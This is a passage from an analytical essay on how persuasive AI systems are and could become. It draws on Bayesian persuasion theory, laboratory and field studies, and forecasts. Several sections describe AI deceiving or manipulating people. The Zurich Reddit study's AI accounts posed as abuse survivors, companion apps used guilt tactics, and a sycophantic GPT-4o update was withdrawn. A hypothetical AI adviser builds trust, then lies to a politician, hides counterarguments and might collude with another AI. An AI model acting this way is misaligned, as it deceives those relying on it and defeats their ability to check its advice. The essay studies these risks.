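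However, vigilance evidently weakens false arguments without blocking them. People are bad at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even with training and even when the liar is three years old. So they have to rely on what they know about the speaker and the subject, which may be very little. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* that AI can spread false beliefs as well as correct them. In the quiz experiment described earlier, Claude also led many people to wrong answers.

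People's vigilance may also work less well on machines. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, points out that a person usually needs knowledge to write fluently about a technical subject and effort to answer someone's particular question, so listeners can reasonably treat both as signs of reliability. A language model does both easily, whether or not it is right, and it has no visible commission to earn. Maynard offers this as a hypothesis about AI designed to be helpful, which he hasn't tested. He also notes that people learn part of their vigilance from experience, as they did with advertising, so they may learn to discount fluent text too.

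These checks give little protection against a persuader that is nearly always right. An AI system that had given someone good advice for years would pass them honestly, and could then use the trust it had earned to mislead that person once.

### What is the most a rational listener will allow?

A perfectly vigilant listener would give every message the weight it deserved. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how far a persuader could still influence such a listener. The listener is *Bayesian*, meaning she starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it by the rules of probability as evidence arrives.

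Their example is a judge who believes that 30 percent of defendants are guilty. She convicts if the probability of guilt reaches 50 percent, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. He can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the results honestly. If his investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 percent of defendants.

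He can do better by designing an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, incriminates all 30 who are guilty and 30 of the 70 who are innocent. When the judge sees an incriminating report, she knows the chance of guilt is exactly one half, which is just enough for her to convict. She therefore convicts 60 percent of defendants, although she knows that 70 percent are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

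No prosecutor could do better than this. Let p be the listener's starting belief, t the level of belief at which she acts, and q the probability that she ends up acting, with p below t. A rational listener can't expect the evidence to move her belief in a particular direction on average, because if she did, she would already have moved it. Her possible later beliefs must therefore average out at p. Her belief is at least t whenever she acts and at least 0 whenever she doesn't, so

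p ≥ q × t + (1 − q) × 0

and therefore

q ≤ p/t

In the prosecutor's case, the limit is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, which he reaches. If the judge initially believed that only 1 percent of defendants were guilty, the limit would be 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Even a superintelligent prosecutor could not get her to convict more than 2 percent of defendants, however many times he spoke to her.

Neither p nor t belongs to the persuader. His skill determines how close he gets to the limit, but the listener's beliefs and the stakes determine where it is. The economist Robertson analyses a version of the example in which the judge especially dislikes convicting an innocent person. She gains Π from a correct verdict, gets nothing if she acquits a guilty defendant, and loses λ if she convicts an innocent one, where λ is larger than Π. Comparing her average payoff from each verdict gives the threshold

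t = (Π + λ) / (2Π + λ)

If λ is twice Π, the threshold is 0.75 and the limit on convictions falls from 0.6 to 0.4. As the threshold approaches 1, the limit falls towards p. A rational listener might demand near certainty before taking a step as drastic as giving away her savings. A persuader's chance of convincing her could then be hardly higher than the probability she initially gave to the step being wise.

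The limit is an average over true and false claims. A persuader with a surprising but true claim and strong evidence can convince nearly everyone, as mathematicians do when they prove an unexpected theorem. For false claims the limit is tighter. At most a share 1 − t of the cases in which the listener acts can involve a false claim, so her chance of acting on one is at most

p(1 − t) / (t(1 − p))

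This is 43 percent in the prosecutor's case and about 1 percent when the judge starts at 0.01.

### How do real listeners differ from the judge?

The limit depends on the assumptions that the listener reasons perfectly, that she and the persuader start with the same beliefs, and that she knows how he produced the evidence. He can't pay or threaten her, because the model covers only influence through information, as Kamenica (2019) explains.

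The persuader also can't misreport the evidence, but dropping this assumption doesn't raise the limit. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that he couldn't gain more through any other form of communication between rational people, because a rational listener discounts the claims of someone who is free to lie.

Some departures from the model make persuasion harder. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) considers an inexperienced prosecutor who doesn't know the initial probability of guilt. The best investigation brings the judge exactly to her threshold for convicting, so a tiny error can ruin it. If the judge's starting belief were 0.29 instead of 0.3, the same incriminating report would bring her only to 0.488, and she would never convict. A persuader who is unsure of the listener has to leave a margin for error, which reduces his gain.

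Other departures make persuasion easier. Suppose 60 percent of defendants are guilty but the judge still believes that only 30 percent are. The same investigation would then lead the judge to convict 77 percent of all defendants, above the limit of 60 percent. In an example from Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, a politician can run a public policy experiment to encourage a bureaucrat to work harder. If the two start with the same beliefs, no experiment raises the bureaucrat's effort on average, but one may if their beliefs differ.

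The limit disappears if the listener ignores how the persuader chose the evidence. A judge who took every incriminating report as proof of guilt would convict every defendant, because the prosecutor could design an investigation that incriminated all of them. Most people are between this judge and the rational one. They know that a salesman leaves things out, but not how much or how damaging the omissions are.

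New ideas are also hard to fit into the model. One objection, raised in a discussion on the forum LessWrong also titled *Bayesian persuasion*, is that nobody could list all the relevant possibilities in most real situations. If an argument raises a possibility the listener has never considered, she has no starting probability for it. A persuader may also change what the listener wants, and so lower her threshold without changing her beliefs about the facts. The friendships and shared houses of the Unification Church may have worked partly this way.

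Kamenica and Gentzkow's method doesn't extend easily to groups in which people care about what the others do and the persuader can speak to each of them privately. Granovetter's rioters were in roughly this position, and so would be the members of a political movement who each consulted the same AI. The limit of p/t is therefore a good guide to how far someone deciding carefully can be persuaded, but real people in groups may be considerably easier to persuade.

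### Could a persuader still go far beyond humans?

One argument for a high limit starts from people's inconsistent preferences. Suppose someone prefers a flat in Leeds to one in York, York to Hull, and Hull to Leeds, and will pay £100 for each move to a flat she prefers. After three moves she is back where she started and £300 poorer. A mind that could see all of a person's inconsistencies might be able to lead that person to any choice it wanted.

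Real people can be very inconsistent. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that threatened 600 people. When the certain option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it, but only 22 percent did when the same outcome was described as 400 people dying. However, the choice was hypothetical, and the students had no settled opinion about it. Somebody actually moving house would probably notice that she was back in the same city. Inconsistencies may also let a persuader move people only between options they already find acceptable, and not to something they hate.

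Another argument is that intelligence helps with almost everything. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others and at most jobs, so a vastly more intelligent mind should also be more persuasive. The evidence from sales is mixed, since intelligence predicted supervisors' ratings of salespeople much better than it predicted actual sales. Larger AI models have shown only modest gains in measured persuasiveness. Neither finding is conclusive about minds far outside the tested range.

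For an AI persuader, lack of practice may be a greater obstacle than lack of intelligence. AlphaZero, a program from 2017, reached superhuman strength at chess by playing millions of games against itself, with a clear result after each one. A persuader can't practise on people nearly as easily, and the results are less reliable because a listener who says she is convinced may only be being polite. Practice against other AI systems might teach it tricks that fail on humans. This makes such a persuader hard to build but doesn't set a limit in principle, and a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect a lot of feedback.

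Detailed personal data, such as years of private messages, might help a persuader more than personalisation has in experiments so far. But people may fall into a fairly small number of types by what convinces them, in which case knowing more than a person's type would add little. Knowing a person extremely well also doesn't guarantee influence over her. Most people know more about themselves than anyone else does, and many smokers still can't talk themselves into quitting.

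The best argument for a high limit is that an AI system could combine the methods of many human persuaders. Each cult leader or salesman wins over only some of the people he meets, but a persuader who could imitate all of them might find an approach that worked on almost anyone. The evidence for the situational view also counts against a low limit, because the more persuasion depends on the match between persuader and listener, the more a persuader gains by being able to change. In the first table of the simple model, persuader A had an effect of 12 points on the doorstep and persuader B had an effect of 10 in text chat, while each averaged 7. A persuader who could act like A on the doorstep and B in chat would average 11.

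How much it gains depends on whether different persuaders succeed with different people. Suppose each of 100 persuaders can win over 1 percent of the population. If they all succeed with the same suggestible people, combining their methods still wins over only 1 percent. If their successes are independent of one another, the combination could win over

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

and if no two of them succeed with the same person, it could win over everybody. The research on hypnosis suggests a good deal of overlap, since some people respond strongly to almost any hypnotist and others to none. The persuader would also have to know which method suited which listener. If it had to try them one after another, most listeners would lose patience or become suspicious long before the hundredth. And some of what made the human persuaders successful, such as a shared house or a reputation for healing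 the sick, isn't a method that can be copied in conversation.

Researchers could estimate the overlap by having the same listeners talk to several persuaders with very different styles, on issues that are equally unfamiliar, and recording which listeners resisted every persuader.

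## Does AI's advantage carry over outside the laboratory?

In almost all the AI experiments described so far, researchers paid the listeners to take part. Nobody pays a voter to chat with a campaign's AI system, and an official can delete an unwanted message unread. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, took part in the largest of these experiments, and its researchers say it is unclear how far people would voluntarily hold such long, fact-filled conversations outside a study.

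### Getting people's attention

Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, accepts in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that AI did well in the experiments. But he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part of influence. He thinks it is harder to get someone's attention, and harder still to change an opinion the person already holds.

He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that a chatbot can persuade a voter for $48 to $75, compared with $100 for ordinary campaign methods. The saving is modest, even though a chatbot's words cost almost nothing, because the estimate includes the cost of reaching people, which a campaign has to pay with or without a chatbot. Chen and colleagues also concluded that a campaign could expand its ordinary methods much more easily than its use of chatbots.

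A hypothetical example shows how much reach matters. Suppose a campaign can either offer 100,000 voters a conversation with an AI or show them an advertisement. If 1 percent of the voters accept the conversation and it wins over 10 percent of those, the campaign gains 100 voters. If half of the voters see the advertisement and it wins over 0.2 percent of those, the campaign also gains 100 voters.

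conversation: 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.10 = 100 votes

advertisement: 100,000 × 0.50 × 0.002 = 100 votes

The conversation with the AI is 50 times as persuasive as the advertisement but wins no more votes, because only one voter in 100 agrees to have it. Raising that to two in 100 would help the campaign as much as making the AI twice as persuasive.

Exposure can vary far more than persuasiveness. In 2024, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand estimated how 13,206 links about COVID vaccines affected Americans on Facebook. Links that fact-checkers flagged as false discouraged vaccination more per view, but few people saw them. Unflagged stories that made vaccines look dangerous had about 46 times as much effect in total. One newspaper article about a doctor who died after his vaccination got more than six times as many views as all the flagged links together. These estimates combine viewing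 figures with survey experiments, so they don't show who refused a vaccine. By comparison, AI's effect in the contest with human experts was only about three times that of ordinary online workers.

Getting people's attention is much easier for the companies that run popular chatbots. Hundreds of millions of people open ChatGPT every week for their own reasons, so anyone who controlled its answers would already have an audience.

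### The secret experiment on Reddit

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers tried to measure AI's persuasiveness among people who weren't paid to take part and didn't know about the study. From November 2024 to March 2025, the researchers' AI-run accounts answered 1,061 posts on r/ChangeMyView, the forum where posters award a delta to anyone who changes their mind. For each post, AI models wrote 16 draft replies, and another model picked the best through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the comments to keep out harmful or unethical content.

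The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the AI. The generic version saw only the post. The personalised version also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model inferred from up to 100 of the person's earlier posts and comments. For the third version, the team trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. The team ranked each version against individual users who had written at least 30 comments in the previous year, and against "experts" who had also earned at least 30 deltas before then.

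| Who commented | Comments that earned a delta | Percentile among users | Percentile among experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 99.4 | 98.2 |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 98.7 | 96.5 |
| AI trained on winning comments | 9.0% | 88.9 | 75.4 |
| Human users, all direct replies | 2.7% | | |

Personalisation made no clear difference, as in most of the experiments described earlier.

The AI accounts used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The model's instructions for inferring posters' traits also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

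The forum's moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers disclosed it (their announcement appears in the AI Incident Database's *META*, 2025). The forum's rules forbade undisclosed AI comments. The moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025).

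The researchers had their university's ethical approval and argued that the question's importance justified breaking the forum's rules. Neither point answers the main objection, that people discussed painful subjects with someone they took for a fellow survivor and had no chance to refuse. The university stood by its approval but gave the principal investigator a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The team later abandoned the study, as The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports.

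The comparison with human users is weak, mainly because the researchers didn't randomly assign posts to AI or human challengers. The human rate of 2.7 percent covers every direct reply, including hasty ones, while the AI submitted only the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts is fairer, but even they probably don't put their full effort into every comment. The researchers also kept the AI away from posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. On the other hand, human users could choose posts where they had something good to say, and the AI couldn't.

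Another problem is that the researchers left out 583 of the 1,061 posts because someone later deleted them. A poster who dislikes the replies may be more likely to delete the post than to award a delta, which would inflate the AI's success rate. If the three versions had equal shares of the remaining 478 posts, their combined rate was about 14.6 percent. In the worst case, none of the deleted posts would have produced a delta, and the rate would be

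14.6 × 478/1,061 ≈ 6.6 percent

This is still more than twice the human rate, though the human figure might need a similar correction.

The AI may also have won some of its deltas by inventing life stories, so its rate probably reflects manipulation as well as argument. Even so, the experiment is reasonable evidence that AI can change minds outside a paid study. It doesn't address Simon's point about attention, because the posters had asked strangers to challenge them.

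### How persuasive is AI in everyday use?

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, compares such experiments with what AI seems to have achieved in the world. The essay appeared in *ForeWord*, the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies rapid AI progress. Linch defines persuasion broadly, including deception, building relationships, capturing attention and founding new ideologies, and by this definition places current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional, such as an ordinary salesperson or diplomat.

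If AI were as good as a professional at all of this, Linch would expect to see far more evidence of it. Programmers quickly adopted specialised AI tools, but Linch sees nothing comparable in sales, marketing or diplomacy, though he admits this is an impression rather than a measurement. Attacks in which AI tricks people also seem rarer than those in which it breaks into computers. In one UK AISI evaluation, Anthropic's model Mythos tried and failed to get malware added to open-source software through manipulation. Linch also cites a March 2026 analysis in which AI-written sales emails did worse than human-written ones, though the analysis comes from a commercial website.

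AI's advantage may not show outside the laboratory because people are hiding its use or haven't yet learned to exploit it, though Linch thinks large covert campaigns would leave visible traces. The newest models may need more time to have an effect, but models from 2024 have had two years. Neither experiments nor chatbot rankings show a sudden rise in persuasiveness since then. Linch reconciles the lack of clear effects outside the laboratory with the results inside it by noting that the experiments test what AI does best, which is arguing in text for a single session towards an outcome researchers can easily measure.

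The Zurich result might suggest that laboratory tests underestimate AI, though the comparison is imperfect. Linch notes that when OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile, compared with the 98th in the live experiment. The two tests measured success differently, and the more successful Zurich versions combined GPT-4o with two other models. The version based on GPT-4o alone reached the 89th percentile.

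Linch's definition of persuasive ability also leaves out how many people talk to an AI system and any trust it has earned by being useful. Real-world effects depend heavily on both. If Simon is right that attention is the main obstacle, even a very skilled AI persuader might have few visible effects. So the lack of visible effects is better evidence that AI has little influence than that it has little skill.

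Few independent studies have measured how well conversational AI persuades people in real campaigns, and companies that sell it benefit from impressive case studies. The evidence on written propaganda is better. In 2025 Morgan Wack and colleagues reported on a website with ties to Russia that had begun using AI to produce its articles. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, apparently because of AI, but in a survey experiment the new articles were about as persuasive as the old ones.

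### How AI could change the situation

AI may pose a risk even if the situational view is right and a cleverer persuader gains little, because AI can also change the situation in which people make up their minds. According to the University of Bath's *Can AI persuade us?*, the main risk may lie in the scale, speed and coordination of AI-generated content rather than in the persuasiveness of individual messages.

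Centola's experiment suggests that someone who ignores one contact may follow several, and a single operator can run many AI accounts. In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT to write posts and interact with one another. They found the network because some accounts had posted the model's standard refusals by mistake, so a more careful operator might have escaped notice. The Zurich team reported that no forum user voiced suspicion that AI had written its comments. However, neither finding shows that simulated agreement changed anyone's mind. Fake accounts also have to reach real people, which is hard if only other fake accounts follow them.

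AI companions already have their users' attention. *Risks from AI persuasion* suggests that people may spend so much time with companions and assistants that these become new channels for manipulation. In 2025 Julian De Freitas and colleagues found that when users said goodbye to popular companion apps, more than a third of the replies used tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. In controlled chats, these tactics increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. But people often stayed out of curiosity or anger, and getting someone to send a few more messages is much easier than changing their vote. Researchers still know little about whether months with a companion would make someone easier to persuade about politics or money.

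An assistant can also influence people without openly arguing for anything. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues reported an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a later survey. An assistant that summarises the news or sorts someone's messages could have a similar effect by leaving things out, and the person might never learn what was missing.

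### Advisers who are usually right

The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* applies this reasoning to government. In its example, a politician ignores her AI adviser's warning about an infrastructure bill, and her state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. After that, she listens when the AI disagrees with her. Later, the AI tries to convince her that a longtime human adviser is undermining her, which is false. Over a month, her staff and a think tank give her supporting evidence, but much of it also comes from AI. When she asks for the other side, the AI shows her only weak counterarguments.

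The argument behind the example is that officials adopt AI because it is useful, and those who trust it work faster than those who check everything, which discourages caution. The AI also helps decide which documents and messages they see, so a correction may never reach them. It doesn't have to deceive them often, because a few lies about important decisions could be enough. A rival AI system might expose the lies, but it might lack access to the evidence or collude with the first system.

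The first step began in January 2026, when the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced that Elon Musk's AI model Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. The rest of the argument is more speculative, because it assumes AI systems that are far more capable than today's and are trying to deceive their users. Its conclusion is also only that most people would accept something slightly outside normal opinion, not that they would believe 1 + 1 = 3.

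One reader of the essay objected that none of this depends much on persuasive skill. Human technical advisers often have biases and considerable influence over politicians, but nobody would call them extremely persuasive. The reader saw the danger as officials deferring to AI because it is competent. The essay's author replied that AI advisers would influence many more decision-makers at once than any human adviser, and would take over much of the thinking that politicians now use to check advice.

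The objection is probably right about what to call the problem, but it doesn't make the problem smaller. An AI system might argue no better than a human adviser and still have far more influence because it had been right a thousand times before. A ceiling on persuasive skill would not limit this influence, and experiments in which strangers talk once would not detect it. The influence also fits neither view neatly, because it depends on one listener's experience of one adviser, but a more capable system would earn that trust more easily.

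People may stop trusting an adviser they catch in a falsehood, as participants did with Claude in the quiz experiment. But those participants sometimes knew the right answer. A politician who dismisses an honest adviser over a false accusation may never find out that it was false.

### Chatbots and delusions

During long conversations with chatbots, some people have come to believe that they had made a world-changing discovery, or that the chatbot was conscious or divine. Linch counts such cases as some evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people in certain respects. Another example is Spiralism, a kind of religion that arose among users of GPT-4o. Its followers posted text online that could lead other copies of the model to adopt the same mystical personality, and those copies then attracted more followers. Most would-be prophets achieve less, but they also have access to fewer people,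 so counting only the converts is misleading, as it is with cult leaders.

These cases also differ from ordinary persuasion because the user often supplies the idea and the chatbot agrees with it. Agreement can still be powerful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after about a week because it flattered users too much. The Forethought essay gives a roughly 30 percent chance that this version was the most persuasive AI model ever released to the public, if persuasion is defined broadly.

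Signs of delusion seem to be rare among users. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That was about 560,000 of the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time. The estimate doesn't show that the chatbot caused or worsened anyone's symptoms. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia, so we would expect many of those 800 million users to have psychotic symptoms.

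Søren Dinesen Østergaard and other Danish psychiatrists searched the records of about 54,000 psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots. They found 38 patients whom chatbot use appeared to have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. The true number is probably higher, because clinicians don't routinely ask patients about chatbots.

People with a history of psychosis or mania seem to be most at risk, though isolation, lack of sleep and very long conversations may also contribute. But in 2025 doctors in California described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe that she was communicating with her dead brother through a chatbot. She had gone a long time without sleep and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis without any chatbot. To find out how much chatbots add to the risk, researchers would have to follow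 heavy users and similar people who aren't heavy users.

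## What does each view imply for forecasts of AI persuasion?

A chatbot that few voters open and an AI adviser that a minister trusts could be equally skilled but have very different influence. A forecast of AI persuasion therefore has to specify whether it predicts growth in skill or in influence. Most forecasts fit one of three models. In the growth model, persuasive ability keeps rising as AI systems improve. In the saturation model, it rises and then levels off. In the product model, influence depends on ability multiplied by several other factors, so greater ability may add little influence if those factors are small.

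### What would count against each model?

If the growth model is right, each clearly more capable generation of AI should persuade better than the last under the same conditions. This should hold on many issues, with stubborn listeners as well as open-minded ones, and when listeners have something to lose by agreeing. Later models should also depend less on speed. In the contest with expert humans, an AI slowed to human speed only tied with the coached debaters, so a much more capable model should win at that speed. If several new generations still only tied, or improved quickly at other tasks without becoming more persuasive, that would be strong evidence against the growth model.

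The growth and saturation models can fit the same results today but soon give different forecasts. Suppose listeners start at an average of 40 and AI now has an effect of 13.9 points, as in that contest. The first row below assumes that each generation adds 0.2 units to the listener's underlying leaning, which has no upper limit, as in the earlier discussion of curves. The second assumes that the effect has a ceiling of 16 points and that each generation closes half of the remaining gap.

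| Model | Now | Next generation | Two later | Three later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 13.9 | 18.8 | 23.6 | 28.1 |
| Saturation | 13.9 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 15.7 |

After one generation, the forecasts differ by nearly 4 points. If individual listeners vary by 20 points, as assumed before, a test of two AI systems on 1,000 listeners each would measure their difference with a standard error of about 0.9 points. One good experiment could therefore distinguish the two curves. If growth were a quarter as fast, the next figure in the first row would be about 15.1, and the curves would take three generations to differ by 2 points.

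Anyone who forecasts that AI persuasion will level off needs to name the ceiling in advance, because otherwise they can explain any new record by raising the ceiling slightly. A ceiling also applies only to the format in which researchers measured it. If AI stopped becoming more persuasive in 14-minute text chats, months of conversation with the same AI might still become more persuasive.

The product model can be written as

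influence = ability × reach × readiness × persistence − counter-persuasion

Readiness adjusts the persuader's effect for how receptive the audience is. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains when people vote, buy or decide. Counter-persuasion is the effect rivals have in the opposite direction.

If the situation mostly determines persuasiveness but talent still plays a part, AI models' laboratory scores could climb for years with little visible change in elections. Their influence could then jump when something other than ability changes, for example when a phone maker builds an assistant into every handset. Evidence against this view would include a new model winning far more votes than its laboratory gain implied, even though the campaign reached the same people as often as before, or a tenfold increase in reach making no difference.

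However, the factors may not be independent, because a better persuader may attract its own audience, as Father Coughlin did on the radio. The product model also has so many adjustable terms that it can explain almost any outcome after the fact. To test it fairly, researchers would have to measure reach, readiness and persistence before they knew the result.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI system has one conversation with each of 5 percent of an electorate, and each conversation has a lasting effect of 1.9 points, which is what remained after five to ten months in the contest with expert humans. The average shift across the electorate is

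0.05 × 1.9 = 0.095 points

Doubling the AI's persuasiveness would produce a shift of 0.19 points, and so would doubling its reach to 10 percent of voters. Reaching every voter, a twentyfold increase, would produce a shift of 1.9 points. Achieving that through persuasiveness alone would require a lasting shift of 38 points in each listener.

The 1.9-point figure may be too high for a real campaign. It comes from paid listeners discussing policy proposals, and voters choosing between familiar candidates have usually been much harder to persuade.

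Someone who moves from 20 to 22 on a 100-point scale of support for a candidate will still vote against that candidate. If only people who cross the midpoint change their vote, the number of changed votes depends on how many people were already near it. Consider an AI that talks to 500,000 people in an electorate of 10 million and shifts their ratings by about two points. If those ratings are spread evenly across the scale, about 1.9 percent of the people, or 9,500 voters, cross the midpoint. If only a fifth as many people are near the middle, the figure is 1,900.

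Each voter who switches from one candidate to the other changes the margin by two votes, so the AI would change it by 3,800 to 19,000 votes. That would not change the outcome of most national elections, but George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000.

An opposing campaign can cancel much of this shift. If it uses an equally persuasive AI on 4 percent of voters, it produces a shift of 0.076 points the other way, leaving a net shift of 0.019 points. If both campaigns then adopt an AI twice as persuasive, most of the added persuasion cancels out, and the net shift rises to only 0.038 points.

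Progress in AI persuasion gives one side an advantage if only that side can use it. According to Clark, the researchers behind the contest think persuasive AI could either strengthen people who already have power or, if it becomes cheap and widely available, help small charities, activists and people without lawyers compete with richer opponents.

Averages are little use when a few people make the decision. Suppose a committee of nine is about to approve a plan by five votes to four, and an AI adviser has a 10 percent chance of changing the mind of each member of the majority. If those chances are independent and nobody in the minority switches, the probability that the plan fails is

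1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

Doubling the adviser's chance with each member raises this to 67 percent. An AI that the nine members already use can easily reach them, so ability and trust matter far more here than in an election. The 10 percent is an invented figure, and experiments with paid strangers are not a good way to estimate it.

### Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion

On 25 October 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" long before its general intelligence surpassed that of humans. He added that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". In the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces, he gave no date and didn't define superhuman persuasion.

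AI had reached superhuman persuasion by early 2026 if the term means persuading strangers in text chats better than experts do, but nothing so far comes close if it means a power over people that no human has had. AI meets even the first definition only if writing fast counts as part of the ability. Altman's prediction that superhuman persuasion would come before superhuman general intelligence is also hard to judge, because people disagree about what general intelligence is, and AI has recently improved faster at advanced mathematics than at persuasion. His prediction of "strange outcomes" is too vague to test, though a religion that spreads through chatbots might qualify.

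Two years later, Altman described a different worry in a podcast interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025). He said most people who think about AI safety fear either bad people using AI or an AI that deliberately takes over. He found a third possibility scarier, in which much of the world talks to one model that keeps learning from those conversations and gradually convinces people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people "pretty hard to persuade". Altman said he hoped Cowen was right.

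This later worry fits the product model better than the growth model. Altman estimated that 10 percent of the world would use ChatGPT that week, so a small effect on each user could add up, and no rival campaign would counter a drift that nobody had noticed. Cowen's experience is only weak evidence against this worry, since students know when a professor is arguing with them. The biased writing assistant described earlier influenced people's opinions in a single session, but nobody has shown that a popular model has gradually changed what a whole population believes. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people assistants with different leanings and comparing their opinions after several months.

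### Can AI persuade people against their own interests?

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made more specific predictions in their essay "AI as Normal Technology", which compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple automated tools. They predicted the same for persuading people "to act against their own self-interest". *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critical reply, quotes both predictions.

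Their reasoning is a version of the saturation model. They accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable, but they think chance plays such a large part in many activities that humans already perform close to the best possible level, so extra capability would help little.

Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise self-interest because listeners in most persuasion experiments have little to lose by agreeing. They criticise tests in which people merely said whether they believed a claim, or gave a £20 bonus to charity, which many people do willingly. The same criticism applies to the 2026 donation experiment. AI's success with gifts of up to £1 doesn't show whether it could persuade someone to empty a savings account.

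The critical reply argues that events are already proving both predictions wrong. On persuasion, it cites debates in which GPT-4 had personal information about its opponents, and cases in which people harmed themselves or planned violence after long conversations with chatbots. Nobody in the debates had to give anything up. The other cases are far more serious, but they don't show what a trained human would have achieved with the same people, some of whom may already have been inclined to act.

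The quiz experiment described earlier is closer to a real test, because participants earned less when a persuader led them to a wrong answer. Claude misled them more often than the human persuaders did. But those humans weren't trained persuaders, and the participants thought they were choosing the right answer, which is different from being persuaded to do something they knew was bad for them.

The prediction therefore remains mostly untested, though there is some evidence against the part about deception. Researchers could test it directly by offering people a choice between two real payments and having AI systems and trained salespeople argue for the smaller one. They could raise the stakes gradually and reimburse any losses at the end.

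The companion prediction about forecasting depends on the same claim that humans are near a limit. According to the critical reply, language models already forecast better than the median member of the public, and the Forecasting Research Institute projects that they will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. If AI then becomes much better than those forecasters, the general argument that humans are near a limit will look weaker, although persuasion could still have a lower ceiling than forecasting.

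In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated their wider argument about misuse in the newsletter they named after the essay. They think slow adoption by organisations will delay AI's effects on jobs but won't protect against misuse, since attackers don't have to wait for organisations to change. In their view, the risk of misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. That makes the counter-persuasion term especially important in forecasts of persuasion.

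### Forecasts that emphasise reach

The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It concluded that AI is often at least as persuasive as non-expert humans in experiments, that evidence from real-world settings is limited, and that manipulation with AI could become more common as the technology improves. The contest with champion debaters and professional canvassers has since extended the comparison beyond non-experts. The other two conclusions still stand, though saying that manipulation "could become more common" is compatible with almost any outcome.

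Simon forecast more firmly in September 2026 that obstacles such as getting people's attention will limit AI's persuasive power "for the foreseeable future". *Don't Panic Yet*, a review from the Knight First Amendment Institute, supports this with evidence from the 2024 elections. It argues that AI had less impact than people claimed because mass persuasion is difficult, target audiences are hard to reach, and social and personal circumstances affect votes more than AI-generated content does.

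Those elections were a fair test of predictions that AI would overwhelm voters in 2024, and the predictions did badly. The elections are a weaker guide to what comes next, because the models that beat expert persuaders arrived later and far more people now use chatbots. Simon's forecast would be wrong if campaigns began winning large numbers of votes through conversations that people freely chose to have.

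### Persuasion in companies' risk frameworks

AI companies publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they will check for in new models. Leaving an ability off the list implies that the company doesn't expect it to cause the kind of harm the framework covers. OpenAI included persuasion in the first version of its framework, in December 2023, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. The highest risk level for persuasion described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. Narayanan and Kapoor later predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at a similar task.

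In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the category. By then its recent models had reached "medium" risk for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company tracks an ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

1. There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
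3. The harm would be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in the sense that nobody could have caused it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
5. The harm would be immediate, or impossible to put right.

OpenAI said that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria, without going through them one by one. It added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

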